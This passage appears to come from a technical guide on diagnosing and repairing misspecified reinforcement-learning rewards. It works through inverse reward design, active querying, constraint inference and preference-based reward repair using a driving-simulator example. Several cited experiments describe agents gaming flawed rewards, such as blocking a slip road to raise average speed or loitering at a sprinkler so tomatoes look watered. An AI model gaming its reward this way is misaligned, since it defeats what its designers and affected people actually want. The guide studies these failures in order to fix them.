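Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each action in each state by itself, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards over time. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If its reward subtracts 1 for each second of waiting and 50 for a crash, both numbers may seem sensible, but waiting for more than 50 seconds is penalised more than crashing.

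Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate in two cases. Designers may tune a separate shaping term, and they may change the reward when watching an agent teaches them something new about what they want.

The simulator's braking weight of −0.5 was probably chosen in a similar way. If so, it is a value that made some agent drive acceptably on the roads the designers happened to try, rather than a measure of how much they mind hard braking.

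### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a method by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended objective, interpreted in the context of the environment where the designers developed it. Two rewards that would have produced the same behaviour in that environment are equally plausible, whichever one the designers wrote down.

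Let w̃ be the written weights and w* the intended ones. Let μ(w̃) be the feature expectations of an agent trained on w̃ in the design environment. The likelihood is

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β w*·μ(w̃))

The product w*·μ(w̃) is the intended reward that the trained agent earns. Designers are therefore likelier to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

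P(w* given w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·μ(w̃)) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β w*·μ(w′)) over every reward w′ that the designers could have written.

Suppose the simulator's designers set the weight on speed gain to 1 and choose a braking weight of −0.5 or −2. Their intended braking weight is also one of these two, with equal prior probability, and β is 2. On the open road, an agent trained with −0.5 overtakes and one trained with −2 follows. If the designers intended −0.5, the first agent earns 1.5 under the intended weights and the second earns 1, so the designers choose −0.5 with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. If they intended −2, the agents earn 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing −0.5 is 12%. On the road with the solid line, both agents follow, so the designers are equally likely to choose either weight.

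| Where the designers tested the reward | Chance of writing −0.5 if they intended −0.5 | Chance of writing −0.5 if they intended −2 | Probability that they intended −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 73% | 12% | 86% |
| Road with the solid line | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The analyst should therefore find out where the designers tested their reward. If they tested it only on roads without overtaking, the written braking weight is not evidence against the drivers' rate.

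Z is hard to compute because each term requires training an agent on a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards. The other replaces Z with the partition function of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, raised to the power β. The second method amounts to training an agent on the written reward, then fitting weights as if an expert had supplied β demonstrations with the agent's average features.

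Demonstrations and written rewards are nevertheless different kinds of evidence. Demonstrations show what drivers do, which is evidence about the intended objective only if the drivers share it. The written reward comes from the designers themselves, but it isn't evidence about situations they never tried. If the designers tested on the open road, their choice favours −0.5 over −2 by about 6 to 1. The hundred drivers' choices favour a rate of 2 over 0.5 by about 1.5 million to 1. Combining the two ratios would still favour a rate of 2, but the second ratio assumes Boltzmann choice and a shared objective, and a small doubt about either assumption matters more than the exact odds.

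### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The designer wrote the reward for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. It sent a robot to a target while trading off distance against time on the grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had not considered, and the researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

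In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava. Every lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on the design map, so the posterior did not narrow down that weight. A second version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square on the design map, but on the test maps one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot that took the written weights literally could walk into the lava, whereas the new method steered it to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

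The harder versions described each square with 50 raw measurements and had no lava feature. The simulated designer scored targets at +1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples or trained a classifier and rewarded its output. Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava. It was much less effective with the classifier, which was likely to misclassify at least one lava square as a target.

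These experiments used small maps and simulated designers whose errors fit the assumed model. Booth and colleagues found that real designers make systematic mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves these out.

### Planning when the reward is uncertain

A posterior helps only if the agent uses its spread. Maximising the average reward over the posterior is the same as maximising the reward with average weights. In the open-road example, overtaking is worth 1.5 with probability 86% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.29. Following is worth 1 either way, so an agent that maximises average reward will overtake.

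Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst-case reward is highest:

best trajectory = the τ that maximises the minimum of w·f(τ) over the sampled w

The worst case for overtaking is 0 and the worst case for following is 1, so this agent follows. In the experiments, taking the worst case separately at each time step was more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory.

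Worst-case planning depends on which reference point is given a value of zero. The figures above use the slow lane. If we use overtaking instead, overtaking is worth 0 under both weights, while following is worth −0.5 under one and +1 under the other. Following now has a worst case of −0.5, below overtaking's 0, so the agent overtakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results with the average features from the design environment, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

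Cautious planning also keeps the agent away from good surprises. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too. They therefore expect the posterior to be used mainly for deciding what to ask the designers.

### Asking the designers

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) takes up that suggestion. In its example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best flight in her design environment costs $7 and has no stops. Weights of −1 per dollar and −5 per stop select it, so she never notices that she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights.

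Her finished reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. To learn how she compares worse flights, the program asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so avoiding an overnight flight must be worth more than $2 to her.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given her true reward. The subtraction gives a low score to questions she would answer almost at random. A question can ask her to choose from a short list of rewards, or to set one or a few weights while the program holds the rest constant.

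Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights and moving around a grid of objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, asking the designer to choose from small random sets of rewards gave better results in new environments than repeatedly asking for a choice from all 10,000 candidates. Well-chosen questions did better still. In another test, the true reward included hundreds of interactions between features. The program could learn this reward from questions about linear rewards, but if it assumed that the true reward was also linear, its uncertainty fell while it still did badly in new environments, which is also a risk for an audit that fits linear weights.

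No such question can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the design environment.

### Keeping the reward and inferring a constraint

Sometimes the written reward is sound but omits a rule. Scobee and Sastry's 2020 method keeps that reward and uses demonstrations to infer which states, actions or features the demonstrators treat as forbidden.

The method assumes the maximum entropy model. A constraint removes the forbidden trajectories from the partition function Z, which raises the probability of all the others. The best constraint removes the most probability without forbidding anything a demonstrator did. The method adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit too little.

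On the road with the solid line, 75 of the hundred drivers follow and 25 take the slow lane. Suppose the simulator doesn't represent the line. Its reward scores overtaking at 1.5, following at 1 and the slow lane at 0, so

Z = e^1.5 + e¹ + e⁰ = 4.48 + 2.72 + 1 = 8.20

and the model predicts that 55% of drivers will overtake. Forbidding overtaking reduces Z to 3.72 and multiplies the probability of each driver's choice by 2.2. The log-probability of the data rises by 79, and the model now predicts that 73% will follow and 27% will take the slow lane, close to the real figures.

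Refitting the weights to explain why nobody overtook would have raised the braking penalty without limit. An agent trained with that penalty would never overtake, even on roads where overtaking is legal. The constraint avoids this problem because it applies only where the line is.

A single exception rules out a strict constraint, so the method can't infer one against overtaking on the original road, where 20 drivers overtook. A manoeuvre can also be missing from the data by chance. If the reward gave each driver a 2% chance of making it, a hundred drivers would all avoid it 13% of the time. The method also can't distinguish a rule from a strong dislike, so the analyst should check for the solid line before adding the constraint.

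### Repairing the reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also keep the written reward, but add a correction g that a neural network learns from people's preferences:

repaired reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, needs a reference policy to compare with, such as an older controller. Each round has four steps:

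1. Train an agent on the current reward, which is the written one in the first round.
2. Record trajectories from the agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Refit g to all the preferences so far.

Suppose the agent overtakes, the reference policy follows, and people prefer following. The written scores are 1.5 and 1. The correction could raise following above 1.5 or lower overtaking below 1, and the preferences alone don't settle which. The method favours lowering the agent's score, because designers more often overrate bad behaviour than underrate good behaviour. The fit minimises

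misfit to the preferences + λ₁ × (average squared corrections in pairs that the written reward ranks correctly) + λ₂ × (average squared corrections to the preferred trajectory in the other pairs)

The first penalty discourages changes to the reward where it already matches people's preferences, and the second discourages raising the score of the preferred trajectory. Both weaken as the written reward ranks more of the collected pairs correctly.

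Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four tasks in which an agent trained on the written reward behaves badly. The last column applies the classification above.

| Task | Written reward | What the trained agent does | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | health and economic outcomes | keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | missing feature: political cost |
| Insulin dosing | low cost of treatment | saves money at the expense of the patient's health | missing feature: health risk |
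| Motorway merging | high average speed | blocks the slip road so that others can't join | means: speed instead of journey time |
| Watering tomatoes | number of tomatoes that look watered | stays at a sprinkler that makes all of them look watered | bad input data |

After two updates, the repaired rewards trained much better agents than every alternative in three of the tasks. In motorway merging, they tied with rewards learned from scratch. By the end, they matched or beat every alternative in all the tasks.

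The tomato task shows why learning a reward from scratch is harder than repairing one. After 1,800 preferences, the reward learned from scratch gave the agent credit for entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one. The true reward gave credit only for the first visit. When the repair method was run without its two penalties, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied it, leaving the other tomatoes dry.

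The evidence has limits. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, each round used between 361 and 6,241 of them, and each result averages only three training runs. The researchers also used trajectories from an agent trained on the true reward to help choose the network settings for all the learning methods, and a real designer wouldn't have those trajectories.

Repair can also stop too soon. Once the agent does better than the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly, the penalties discourage further changes, even if the reward underrates an option that would be better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that an agent whose policy has stopped changing does at least as well as the reference if preferences contain no errors and follow regret. This guarantee is useful only if the reference is reasonably good.

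### Replacing, reweighting or correcting

When the fault is a weight that sets the wrong trade-off rate, the simplest repair is to change that weight and leave the rest. In the running example, the braking weight changes from −0.5 to −2. This change is easy to inspect and reverse.

Replacing the entire reward with the fitted weights is riskier. The fit may have returned 0 for a feature that never varied, or a collision penalty that reflects only the limit on large weights. Copying these into the simulator would introduce new faults. Replacement makes sense when the written reward predicts almost nothing and the recordings cover the situations the agent will face. Designers need another source for the weights that the recordings don't determine. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation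 valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60.

A learned correction is most useful when people can recognise bad driving but can't name the missing feature. It leaves the written reward in place wherever the preferences give no reason to change it. However, the correction is a neural network that nobody can read term by term. It can also hide a fault that somebody should fix at the source, as the segment correction did for the gate in Nottingham. If the correction is large mainly when the car is close to the one in front, the designers can add following distance as an ordinary feature and refit.

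### Testing the corrected reward in new situations

A corrected reward has been fitted to the old situations, so good behaviour there is weak evidence that the reward is correct. The most informative new situations are those where the remaining candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. On the original road, following is best at every rate in the drivers' 95% interval, from 1.4 to 2.6, so more driving there can't distinguish between these rates. On a road where overtaking gains 2 units more than following, overtaking is best at a rate of 1.4 and following is best at 2.6. The designers can watch both behaviours and say which they want.

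*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates this search. Its program proposes test environments, and a designer revises the reward after each one. In experiments with simulated designers and six starting environments, the program's choices led to significantly better rewards than random environments or ones that a simple rule rated as difficult. One of the most useful was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the automated car crashed, a failure that an analyst who tested only in heavy traffic would have missed.

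Designers may find it hard to write one reward that works in all these environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that they write a separate reward for each environment. It then uses these rewards to infer a distribution over the true reward, much as inverse reward design does from a single reward.

The analyst should train several new agents on the corrected reward, some of them for longer than usual. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that longer training on their repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in the pandemic and motorway tasks but eventually made insulin dosing worse, which a short run would not have shown.

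The corrected reward should also go through the checks that need no demonstrations, including the indifference point, because changing one weight can alter how much risk is worth taking. People should then rank drives by the old and new agents without knowing which agent produced each drive. The trajectory alignment coefficient can measure how well the corrected reward agrees with these rankings, although Muslimani and colleagues warn that it will mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what people believe. The rankings should come from passengers and other road users as well as from the engineers who chose the new weights.
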